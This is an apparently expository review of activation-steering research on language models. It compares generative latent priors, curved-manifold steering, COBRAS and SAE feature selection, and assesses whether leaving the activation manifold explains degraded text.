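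All three tests compared GLP with uncorrected steering. Comparing GLP with simpler corrections, such as rescaling or discarding the components along which natural activations hardly vary, would show how much of the gain requires a large generative model.

### Costs and remaining flaws

The GLP for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, more than 40% as many as the language model. Moving through 20 noise levels takes 19 steps, each of which runs the whole network. This requires roughly $19 \times 3.4 = 65$ billion multiplications per token, compared with about 8 billion for the language model itself. Correcting a single layer therefore takes about eight times as much computation as running the model.

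Each layer also needs either its own GLP or one shared with other layers. In Llama 1B, a GLP shared across all 16 layers generated slightly less realistic activations at the middle layer than a GLP of the same size specialised for that layer, with a Fréchet distance of 0.66 compared with 0.55.

GLP corrects each token's activation separately, so it can't make the activations across an answer consistent with one another or remove a feature that is active in the wrong context.

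The denoiser also receives only the noisy mixture, not the activation from before steering. If the noise hides a detail such as a name or a number, GLP fills in a plausible one, which may be wrong. Luo and colleagues suggest that a version that can use the clean activation could lose less information.

Many of the corrected outputs are still bad. Luo and colleagues asked the model to solve a cubic equation while steering it with a feature for proper nouns and significant dates. Without the correction, it produced a list of multiple-choice options. With the correction, it produced a false history of the equation, including a computer that "finally" solved it in the 1990s. This text matches the feature better but doesn't answer the question. The tests didn't score instruction following, so this kind of failure would not lower the method's scores.

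### Later models of activations

*Generative Latent Priors* have since been applied outside language, in models that process proteins as sequences of amino acids.

 

*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) combines the correction with a true clamp. The correction changed the measured biological properties even at a steering strength of zero, so the researchers subtracted this shift when they reported the effect of steering up or down. Without such a baseline, researchers could attribute a change to the steering vector when the correction caused it.

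*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model in place of a steering vector. The model learns the distribution of activations that goes with a written description, such as "Be helpful". To steer, it moves an activation partway towards noise using a description of the current behaviour, then back using a description of the desired one.

UniSteer calculates the path towards noise by running the model in reverse, without adding random noise. The activation would return unchanged if the description were the same in both directions and the arithmetic were exact. This method preserves more of the original information than GLP does, but it would also preserve the damage in a badly clamped activation, so it is better suited to editing natural activations than to repairing damaged ones.

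On ten AxBench concepts in Qwen2.5-7B, UniSteer scored 0.68 out of 2, compared with 0.60 for LoReFT, which trains a separate edit for each concept, and 0.11 for a difference of means. In Llama-3.2-1B, LoReFT scored higher, 0.42 to 0.36. UniSteer also had the highest persona scores in all three models that Shi and colleagues tested. But these averages include only answers with a coherence score above 40, so they don't show how often the text broke down. The experiments also left out long answers and multi-step reasoning.

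*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLAS, a method that avoids much of the damage without modelling the distribution of activations. FLAS trains a small network to move an activation in three steps, each of which depends on the activation's current position and a description of the concept. The training loss measures how well the steered language model predicts example answers that show the concept, so it penalises any movement that makes those answers less likely, whether or not the result resembles a natural activation.

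| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Prompting | 0.76 | 1.09 |

These are AxBench scores for concepts absent from the training data. FLAS used the same strength for every concept. Its fluency and instruction scores stayed high over an eightfold range of strengths, while those of three simpler methods collapsed. The network for the 9B model has 255 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the GLP for Llama 8B. Moving the activation in one step instead of three lowered the score on the 2B model from 1.02 to 0.84, so some of the benefit comes from changing direction along the way.

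Other work compares two distributions instead of learning one. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) interprets several existing steering methods as moving an activation in the direction that most increases

$$\log \frac{p_+(h)}{p_-(h)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the densities of activations with and without the desired property. This ratio gives a direction for steering, but no warning that an activation has left the manifold. If $p_+$ is $10^{-12}$ and $p_-$ is $10^{-15}$, the ratio is 1,000, even though the activation is extremely unlikely under both distributions. Keeping the activation natural requires a separate limit on how small $p_+$ can become.

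GLP cannot judge whether an activation fits its context. A model that took the prompt into account could address this. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trains models to predict the activations of an answer from those of the prompt, using 500,000 prompts with four sampled answers each. These models were built for forecasting, not steering, and predict only the average activation over a whole answer, which is too coarse to correct individual tokens.

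Their flow-based model, a relative of GLP, was not clearly better than a bell curve centred on a predicted mean. The bell curve had a slightly lower error on new prompts from the same source, but the flow-based model had a lower error on two unfamiliar sets. Both overestimated the variance among answers to a prompt by about 30% to 96%. A filter based on either model would therefore tend to accept answers whose average activation was unusual for the prompt.

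## Steering along a fitted curved manifold

In a language model's activations, the days of the week form a loop in calendar order, with Thursday on the far side from Monday. If the loop were a perfect circle with a radius of 10 units, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 19.5 units long, and its midpoint would be 7.8 units from the circle, in the empty space near the centre. The path around the circle through Tuesday and Wednesday would be longer, at 26.9 units, but would stay on the circle throughout.

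A straight push can therefore pass through unnatural activations even when it starts and ends at natural ones. A Generative Latent Prior is meant to repair those activations after the push. Another approach is to fit a curve to natural activations and move along it, so there is less to repair.

### Fitting the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this approach in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the residual stream at the last token, at layer 28 of 32. Seven starting days and seven increments give 49 questions, seven for each answer. They then built the curve and steered along it:

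1. Use PCA to reduce the activations to 64 dimensions.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives one point per weekday.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, that passes exactly through the seven points and closes into a loop.
4. Choose a position on the curve, overwrite the 64-dimensional part of a prompt's activation with that point, and run the remaining layers.

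If $s(u)$ is the point on the curve at coordinate $u$, the path between two days with coordinates $u_0$ and $u_1$ is

$$s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big),$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The straight path between their average activations $h_0$ and $h_1$ is

$$(1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1.$$

For weekdays, $u$ is the angle around the loop. If the days were evenly spaced with Monday at 0°, Tuesday would be at 51° and Friday at 206°. The midpoint between them along the curve would be at 129°, between Wednesday and Thursday, while the midpoint of the straight line is the average of the Tuesday and Friday activations.

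The researchers repeated this with months of the year, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. Letters and ages have a first and a last value, so their curves are open, and each value's coordinate is its position in the known order.

A smooth loop can pass through any seven points, so a good fit doesn't show that natural activations lie between the days. Placing activations there and checking what the model predicts gives better evidence.

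### Measuring how natural the outputs are

The model's answer is a probability distribution over the seven days, plus an "other" entry for the rest of the vocabulary. When the right answer is Friday, the model puts most of the probability on Friday and much of the rest on Thursday and Saturday. The output distributions therefore also form a loop, which Wurgaft and colleagues call the behaviour manifold. Researchers already knew about the loop in the activations, but the loop in the outputs was a new finding.

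To fit a curve to these distributions, the researchers took the square root of every probability. Ordinary distances between the results are then proportional to the Hellinger distance between the distributions:

$$d_H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}.$$

This distance runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. Moving 4% of the probability from an answer that had all of it to one that had none gives a distance of 0.14, while changing an even split between two answers to 54% and 46% gives only 0.03.

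The steering experiments use a closely related measure. At each of 50 points on a path, the researchers recorded the output distribution $p_k$ and found its distance from the nearest distribution $q$ on the behaviour manifold $M_y$. The sum is the path's energy:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{50} \min_{q \in M_y} \left(-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_{k,i}\, q_i}\right).$$

A path would have zero energy if all its outputs matched natural ones. The table also gives the correlation between distances between activations and distances along the behaviour manifold.

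| Task | Correlation, straight | Correlation, along curve | Energy, straight | Energy, along curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.999 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 0.36 | 0.999 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Following the curve reduced the energy by a factor of 2.8 on average and moved the prediction through the days in order. On the straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint "other" sometimes had more probability than any single day.

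The jumps could account for most of the difference on weekdays. If natural outputs put nearly all their probability on one day, an even split between Monday and Thursday is about 0.35 from the nearest natural output. Three such points would add up to more than the straight path's total energy of 0.93, so the outputs may be close to natural along most of the line and clearly unnatural only during a short jump.

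For ages, even the curved path gives an average distance of about 0.10 per point, equivalent to an answer's probability falling from 100% to 81%. The straight path averages 0.27, equivalent to a fall from 100% to 58%.

This tests the manifold explanation more directly than fitting a validity factor to the outputs does. The researchers fitted the activation curve without using the steered outputs, then found that steering off the curve made those outputs less natural. But an unnatural distribution isn't the same as degraded text, since a model that splits its probability between Monday and Thursday still answers with a grammatical word.

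The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers replaced the whole activation on the straight path but changed only the 64 main components on the curved one, which keeps more of what the prompt contributed. Some of the straight path's higher energy may come from that loss. The jumps are easier to attribute to the path itself, because the line between two days doesn't pass near the days in between.

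### From natural outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 steps along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line and adjusted the path in the first 32 of the 64 dimensions to minimise the squared Hellinger distance between the actual and intended outputs. It used no information about the activation curve except its two endpoints.

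They then measured how closely the result followed the activation curve, using an $R^2$ that equals 1 if every point lies on it.

| Task | Straight line | Optimised path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Optimising for natural outputs brought the activations closer to the curve in all four tasks, but only about halfway to a perfect match on ages. The $R^2$ scores probably overstate the match, because they count only the directions in which the curve extends. An optimised path could leave the curve in other directions without lowering its score.

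When the search involved letters, ages or months, the researchers added a small penalty for activations whose length differed from that of the endpoints, to keep the search from drifting into a "high-norm shortcut". The need for this penalty suggests that some abnormally long activations also produce the intended outputs, at least for the single next token. This counts against a strict version of the manifold explanation, because it means that a natural output doesn't guarantee that the activations behind it were natural.

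### Three ways to measure a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all these methods as finding the shortest path between two activations, under different definitions of length. A metric is a rule that gives the length of a small step at each location. They compare three:

- The *flat metric* gives a step its ordinary length everywhere, so the shortest path is a straight line.
- The *density metric* makes steps longer where natural activations are rare, so the shortest path follows the data.
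- The *pullback metric* measures how much a step changes the model's output, so the shortest path changes the output no more than necessary.

Under the density metric, a step of ordinary length $\ell$ counts as

$$\frac{\ell}{\sqrt{\alpha\,\rho + \beta}},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of natural activations and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, a step counts as about its ordinary length where the density is 1 and as ten times that where the density is zero. In the circle example, the line from Monday to Thursday would be almost 195 long if it ran entirely through empty space, while the path around the circle would still be about 27. The researchers didn't estimate the density at every point; their spline stands in for the path that this metric would choose.

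For the pullback metric, suppose a small step $\Delta$ changes the output, in square-root coordinates, by $J\Delta$. Its squared length is then

$$\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 + \epsilon\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A step that leaves the output unchanged costs almost nothing, however unnatural the activation becomes. With seven weekdays and "other", the output can vary in only a handful of directions, while the activation has 4,096. The pullback metric therefore ignores the departures that Grant and colleagues call harmless, but it also ignores any damage that doesn't affect the next weekday token.

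Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the density and pullback metrics give approximately the same paths. The reverse test supports this for weekdays, months and letters, but less strongly for ages.

### Grids, cylinders and a moving car

A curve can describe only one quantity, so the researchers also fitted surfaces. They assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and showed Llama a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The model learned the layout from this text alone, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the predicted position horizontally or vertically, with almost no change in the other direction. Moving in a straight line instead made the predicted position jump across the grid. A 9 × 9 cylinder gave similar results.

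The representation of weekdays also has a second dimension. In Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers grouped questions by how many days they added, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed its own circle, and the circles stacked into a curved cylinder. In the first three groups, moving around a circle kept the days in order, while larger additions made the model less certain of its answer. In principle, a researcher could therefore change the model's confidence separately from the day it predicts.

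They also trained a small network to predict the next video frame of Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build up speed to leave a valley. When they steered the car's position from one side to the other along the fitted curve, the decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly. When they steered along the straight path, the car was blurred or in an ambiguous place, then suddenly appeared at its destination.

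In the reverse test on the car, optimising for natural outputs reduced the average distance to the curve from 2.22 to 0.29. This result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers calculated the "output" distribution from the activation's distances to points on the fitted curve. Matching a natural distribution therefore almost requires being near the curve. The blurred frames are better evidence, because the network's own decoder produced them.

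### Learning the geometry without labels

To fit the spline, someone must label each question with its answer and decide in advance whether the values form a loop or a line. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) removed both requirements by learning an approximation of the pullback metric. They assume only that a useful approximation of a smooth manifold can be learned, not that a true one exists.

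The method uses a geometry-aware autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation of 4,096 numbers into one number per possible answer, such as seven for the days of the week. Training makes the Euclidean distance between two encodings match the Hellinger distance between the outputs the two activations produce. A decoder learns to rebuild the activation from its encoding. The method doesn't need labeled questions, but it does need a list of the possible answers.

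To find a path, the researchers start with 50 steps along a straight line. They then move the points between its ends to minimise the path's total length under the learned metric, which measures how much each step changes the encoding. They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again at layer 28, against their own versions of the straight line and the spline.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
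|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy, spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy, autoencoder | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Final probability of target, line or spline | 5% | 13% | 6% | 14% |
| Final probability of target, autoencoder | 20% | 47% | 7% | 79% |

These energies are on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful. The autoencoder's path was about 12 times as natural as the spline's on weekdays and 2.4 times as natural as the straight line on months. On letters and ages it was less natural than both the spline and the straight line. For ages, the autoencoder's path reached its target, but the model's top prediction passed through only 14% of the values between the start and the target, compared with 95% for the spline.

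Oozeer and colleagues partly attribute the worse energies to the weakness of the other two methods, which hardly moved the model and so stayed close to its natural outputs. That explanation also applies to the comparison between the line and the spline. Both changed only the 64 main components, which removes the unevenness in the original experiment, and their energies were nearly equal. But for weekdays, the model's top prediction was a weekday at only 4–5% of the points on either path. Because both methods mostly failed to steer the model, comparing them can't show whether a curved path is better than a straight one.

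It is unclear why the spline failed here after working in the original study. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that 64 dimensions retain too little of the activation, but Wurgaft and colleagues steered successfully with the same number. The two studies used different model versions and different questions, and either difference could have affected the result.

The autoencoder's advantage has a similar problem. Its path replaced all 4,096 dimensions of the activation, while the line and spline replaced 64. The higher final probability probably comes from replacing more of the activation. It can't come from the route, because every path between two days ends at the target day's average activation. When the researchers trained 22 autoencoders on the 64-dimensional activations instead, all of them steered about as poorly as the straight line.

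The researchers leave a comparison with a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions to future work. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the energies how much of the improvement on weekdays and months comes from bending the path.

They checked whether the encoder approximates the pullback metric well. For weekdays, they calculated the exact metric by differentiating through the last three layers, which took about three minutes per path instead of 30 seconds. The paths found with the exact and approximate metrics differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints and had the same energy. However, both searches started from the same straight line, so the paths would also agree if neither search had moved far from it.

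### Moving towards real examples on a sphere

A list of possible answers exists for weekdays but not for a quality such as truthfulness. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, by Dalili and colleagues, presents a method called COBRAS that uses only activations from examples with and without the desired property, so it doesn't need a list or a fitted curve.

COBRAS treats the activations at one layer as points on a sphere, because the standard deviation of the activation norm was only 2.5% to 7.3% of the average norm in the four models tested. After steering, it restores each activation's original norm. Restoring the norm doesn't by itself keep an activation on the manifold, so COBRAS depends on the examples to choose a sensible direction.

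The steering direction is based on the Schrödinger bridge. If particles start at the undesired activations and move randomly over the sphere, they are unlikely to end up distributed like the desired activations. The Schrödinger bridge is the smallest change to their random motion, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that makes their final distribution match that of the desired activations.

With a finite set of examples, an algorithm calculates how strongly to match each undesired example with each desired one, favouring pairs that are close together. To steer a token, COBRAS averages the directions from the token's current activation towards the desired examples and subtracts the average direction towards the undesired ones, giving nearby examples more weight in both averages. COBRAS then takes a small step along the sphere and recalculates the direction, so the path can bend as its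 surroundings change.

Two factors limit the size of the steps. One reduces steering when the activation already points towards the desired examples. The other, the support gate, reduces it when the prompt is unlike the examples:

$$g = \min\left(1,\; \frac{1 - r}{1 - p}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of a reference set of prompts that have more support from the examples than the current prompt does, and $p$ is a chosen threshold. With $p = 0.9$, a prompt with less support than 95% of the reference set gets half the usual steering, and one with less support than all of them gets none. This guards against steering a question about arithmetic with examples about popular misconceptions.

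The main score on TruthfulQA is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. The toxicity scores come from a separate test, and lower is better.

| Model | Unsteered | Best earlier method | COBRAS | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 40.0 | 40.3 | 0.255 | 0.138 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 0.207 | 0.096 |
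| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 63.5 | 68.1 | 0.218 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 69.2 | 69.7 | 0.194 | 0.114 |

COBRAS clearly improves on the unsteered models. Its lead over the best earlier method is no larger than the variation between runs in three of the four models, the exception being Llama. Some of the gain in truthfulness came with less informative answers. In Mistral, truthful answers rose from 42% to 85%, while informative ones fell from 95% to 80%. In the toxicity test, perplexity rose by at most 11%, so the text did not become incoherent. An earlier method reduced Falcon's toxicity further, to 0.076, but raised perplexity from about 15 to 76.

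With steering fitted on TruthfulQA, the models also kept most of their accuracy on MMLU and school maths problems. Much of this benefit comes from the gate. Dalili and colleagues added a simpler gate, based on distances to the nearest examples, to three other steering methods in Llama, and those methods also stayed close to the unsteered accuracy. However, the simpler gate lowered the TruthfulQA scores of the four methods by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

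The sphere seems to help as well, since replacing it with straight-line geometry lowered performance on both TruthfulQA and the unrelated tests. But this experiment compares two shapes that the researchers chose in advance, so it doesn't test whether following the actual shape of the data is better than either.

### Personas, landmarks and stronger steering

Personas are a harder case than weekdays because they have no natural order. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 character descriptions, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict. For each character, they averaged the activations over 40 questions and subtracted the average activations without a persona. They connected similar characters in a network, found the shortest route between two of them and smoothed it into a curve. Each point on the curve gave them a vector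 to add to the model's activations.

The test covered at least 20 turns of dialogue at each of ten points between two personas. In Llama, for pairs where the curve differed most from a straight line, the average similarity between a persona's replies was 0.58 with straight paths and 0.72 with curved ones. Where the curve was nearly straight, the two methods performed about equally, as expected from the geometric explanation.

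Similarity between replies is a risky measure of coherence, because a model that repeats itself would also score well. Human ratings of 100 dialogues don't have this problem, and the curved paths scored higher on them, at 3.82 to 3.41 out of 5. These results extend curved steering to longer conversations, but they don't fully show that the steered activations stay on the manifold. The curve describes differences between average activations, and adding a point from it to a particular token's activation can still produce an unnatural combination.

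Fitting a curve for a landmark such as the Eiffel Tower would also be difficult because it has no obvious coordinate, whereas weekdays have positions around a loop and personas have other personas nearby. One possibility, which none of these studies tried, is to use how much a text concerns the tower, from no mention to a passing reference to a whole article. Like a difference of means, a curve through the average activations for these texts would include related features.

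*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, using up to 500 open-ended concepts. No activation-steering method made the models express a concept more strongly than the paper's main prompting method did without also causing more side effects overall. The comparison included methods with curved steering paths, such as FLAS, but not spline steering or COBRAS, so it doesn't show how well those two work on open-ended concepts.

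Long answers would also require a different intervention than the weekday experiments used. Wurgaft and colleagues overwrote the activation at the last token and measured only the next prediction. Placing every token of an essay at the same point on a curve would erase whatever distinguished the tokens in those 64 dimensions. Steering at layer 28 also leaves few layers in which a disturbance could grow.

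Curves fitted to natural activations provide no guidance beyond the strongest natural example. On the weekday loop, moving past Sunday leads back to Monday. On an open curve, the spline continues in a straight line after the last data point, which is linear steering. A method that stays on the curve therefore can't reproduce a clamp at ten times a feature's maximum. It might not need to, because the natural activation of a text entirely about a bridge already includes the related features that a clamp leaves out. But steering to that activation might only produce an ordinary essay about the bridge, rather than make the model describe itself as the bridge.

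## How much of the damage leaving the manifold explains

Generative corrections, fitted curves and trained vectors can all give better results than a plain push, but none of them changes only an activation's distance from natural ones. To judge how much that distance matters, it helps to split the usual explanation into four premises:

1. Activations from ordinary text fill a limited region of activation space.
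2. A large clamp moves activations out of that region.
3. The later layers process activations unreliably there.
4. This unreliable processing causes the bad text.

A critic can accept that clamps leave the region and still deny that this is why the text breaks down.

### Testing the premises

Few researchers dispute that activations fill only a limited region of activation space. Evidence that token embeddings do not form a smooth surface weakens the case for a smooth manifold, but a region with a rough shape can still be limited.

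There is plenty of evidence that steering leaves the region, but leaving it isn't enough to cause damage. Mishra and colleagues proved that no prompt can produce a steered activation, and their proof covers even pushes too small to affect the text. Grant and colleagues tested three kinds of intervention, and all three also left the region by a looser standard, the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud must travel to turn it into another. Some of these interventions still controlled the model accurately.

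Later layers do not always become unreliable when activations leave the data manifold. Grant and colleagues describe a case in which later layers use only the sign of a stored value. Replacing 3 with 0.5 then has no effect on the output, even if 0.5 never occurs in that context. Some departures also have little effect because they stay within a plateau, a region of activation space where the output barely changes.

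Distance from the manifold does seem to matter on average, at least in small networks. Grant and colleagues trained networks to classify artificial data, used some of the classes to learn which directions to edit, and tested the same edits on the other classes. The further the edited activations were from natural ones, the less often the edits worked. Distance accounted for 73% of the variation in success. This is a correlation, and the networks didn't generate text.

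The last premise, that unreliable processing causes the bad text, is the hardest to test. Damage rises with steering strength, but stronger steering also shrinks other features more and makes the steered concept more dominant, and either effect could cause the damage. O'Brien and colleagues found that steering a philosophy feature did as much harm as steering a refusal feature, which fits all three explanations. The validity curves that Xu and colleagues fitted don't show which is right either, because the researchers assumed that validity falls with distance.

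Their model predicts that $L$, the constant that sets how slowly validity falls, is larger for directions that run parallel to the manifold than for directions that cut across it. Researchers could test this by estimating each direction's angle to the manifold from natural activations alone and checking whether the angles predict the fitted values of $L$.

### Features that detect and features that drive

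One rival explanation is that researchers often choose the wrong feature. If a feature hardly affects the target concept, clamping it at moderate strength does nothing, so the researcher increases the strength until the text degrades. A better feature would not have needed such a large push.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. They multiply each feature's decoder direction by the unembedding and list the 20 tokens with the highest scores. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list.

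For the output score, they steer the model with a large factor of 10 on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They then take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If this token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they calculate

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

with and without steering, and subtract one from the other. A feature that makes one of its own tokens the top prediction, with a probability of 80%, scores about 0.8.

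They tested 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features scored highly on both.

A feature at layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" has an output score of only 0.000005. Steering with it did nothing useful at moderate strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. By contrast, a feature at layer 22 for "hair" has an output score of 0.81. At its best strength, the model wrote a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at high strength it wrote "hair" over and over.

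The "primary" example doesn't fit the manifold explanation well. "School" is a sensible word to follow "primary", so the model behaved as if every token it had just written were "primary". This looks more like normal processing of a false signal than unreliable processing. But the wrong-feature view has trouble explaining the "hair" example, where a well-chosen feature also produced gibberish when the researchers pushed it too far.

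Arad and colleagues then repeated part of AxBench on Gemma-2-9B and kept only the features with an output score of at least 0.1. AxBench scores are harmonic means, with a maximum of 2.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE features, filtered by output score | 0.55 | 0.47 |
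| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.08 | 1.07 |

The two- to threefold gain they report is relative to the original AxBench results. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judging model may explain why the unfiltered run scored so much higher than the original. The filtered scores also leave out concepts whose features failed the filter, while the published scores for LoRA and prompting include all concepts.

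The paper's steering formula passes on the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, so some of the lost fluency may come from that error rather than from the chosen feature. The output score also favours features near the end of the network, where steering has few remaining layers to disrupt. A high score may therefore reflect a safer layer for steering as well as a better feature.

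### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen, in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's tokens on which each SAE feature was active, and treated a share above a threshold as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They scored these predictions with a version of the F1 score, which is high only if a feature is active on most posts with the tag and few without it. They kept only tags with enough posts and features with an output score above 0.001, then selected the 50 best tag-feature pairs from each forum.

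They steered with a true clamp and added the SAE error back. They tried clamp values from 100 to 575 in steps of 25 and chose one for each feature, then tested it on different instructions from those used to choose it. On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result but below prompting. On Llama 3.1 8B, they did not manage to steer well.

Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which suggests that much of the gain came from matching features to accurate labels rather than from separating input features from output features. Simpler labels also helped the prompted model, so part of the improvement came from easier concepts. Some of the low SAE scores in AxBench may also be marking errors, because the judging model sometimes failed to detect the concept. For example, it gave no marks for "cavalry" to an answer that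 had introduced a horse.

Two other studies differ on how much the direction matters. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the activations of positive and negative examples are well separated. In artificial data with a known feature direction, the difference of means was also close to that direction when separation was good. This supports the wrong-direction view, but the evidence is correlational and covers only one steering method.

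*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) compared difference-of-means vectors with random ones. As long as the text stayed fluent, both made much the same tokens more likely, the ones easiest to promote in that context. If a concept doesn't fit the context, even the right direction can't introduce it without harming fluency. The tendency to promote the easiest tokens could also explain why a weak push with a tennis feature changed a model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer.

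Choosing a better feature is partly a way of staying on the manifold, because a feature that works at a lower strength moves the activation less. The gains from better selection therefore show that researchers can avoid some of the damage, but not what causes it when they push activations too far.

### One vector, four tasks

Another rival view is that the layers after the push are so nonlinear that "more of a direction" has no stable meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different lengths. At each length, it steers towards only one of the tasks. In another experiment, two vectors each steer towards a different task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

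These results contradict both properties that Olah used to describe linear representations, scaling and addition.

As the coefficient $\alpha$ grows, the direction of $h + \alpha v$ turns from $h$ towards $v$ along an arc. After normalisation, the four lengths therefore give the next layer four different directions, and the model can respond differently to each. The basins described by Finlayson and colleagues would allow this, since a straight line can pass through several of them.

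The experiment shows that a model can process unusual states coherently only if the four states are unusual enough. If even the longest vector is a small fraction of the activation norm, all four activations may lie close to natural ones. But if the model writes well with a trained vector as long as the activation itself and produces gibberish with a difference-of-means vector of the same length, then length alone can't determine the damage. If the two resulting activations are also equally far from natural ones by a good measure, distance alone can't determine it either.

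Even that result would have limits. Training searches for vectors that work, so finding one unusual activation that the network handles well doesn't show that it handles most of them well. An SAE's decoder direction, by contrast, is not trained to keep the steered text coherent. A weaker form of the manifold explanation could still be true, in which later layers fail on most distant activations but not all.

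One objection is that vectors built for this purpose are unnatural and reveal little about real features. Hewitt replies that there is no better reason to call difference-of-means vectors and SAE directions natural. Averages of activations are odd objects too, and trained vectors often steer better while preserving quality. He invites critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes his examples, but accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may behave linearly.

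The effect of clamping a feature at one strength is weak evidence of its effect at another. Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum activation could represent something other than a very strong version of that feature, even if the output reads well.

### A concept that leaves no room for others

An overwhelming concept might spoil the text even if the activation were completely natural. A document that repeats the word "hair" a thousand times produces natural activations by definition, and the best prediction for its next word is "hair". If a clamp puts the model in a similar state, repetition is the correct output. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which a person can ignore, and strong steering to an obsession or a delusion.

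Jørgensen and Hansen's examples fit this view well, because the model's sentences are grammatical and its mistakes follow from the clamped concept. With a China feature clamped, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. With an ornithology feature clamped, it described Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird raised among finches. With an alcohol feature clamped, it correctly translated "good evening" into French but added advice to drink responsibly.

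Other failures are harder to explain this way. Nothing about philosophy implies that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, and a tendency to refuse doesn't imply wrong answers to school maths problems. The Eiffel Tower experiment is also evidence against this explanation. The prompted model wrote more about the tower than the steered one did, yet its answers were much more fluent. If writing more about the tower caused the damage, the prompted answers should have been worse.

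A clamp raises the tower feature on every token, including words such as "the", while a prompt mentions the tower where it fits. The damage may therefore come from a signal that never varies. This explanation describes the same problem as the off-manifold one, because a feature that is fully active on every token of a long answer is unlike anything in ordinary text. The two differ only over whether the later layers malfunction or respond sensibly to a strange input.

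### What correcting the activation shows

The best evidence for the manifold explanation is that making steered activations more natural improves the text. Luo and colleagues found that their Generative Latent Prior improved fluency at the same concept score. Neither an overwhelming concept nor a poor choice of SAE feature can explain that gain, since the answers with and without the prior expressed the concept equally strongly and used the same features.

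The correction gave only a partial gain, so the remaining damage could have a different cause, or the correction could be too crude to remove it. The correction also changes the direction of the push and may add related features, so it could help by supplying a better direction. That would still partly support the manifold explanation, because the better direction comes from a model that learned only which activations are natural.

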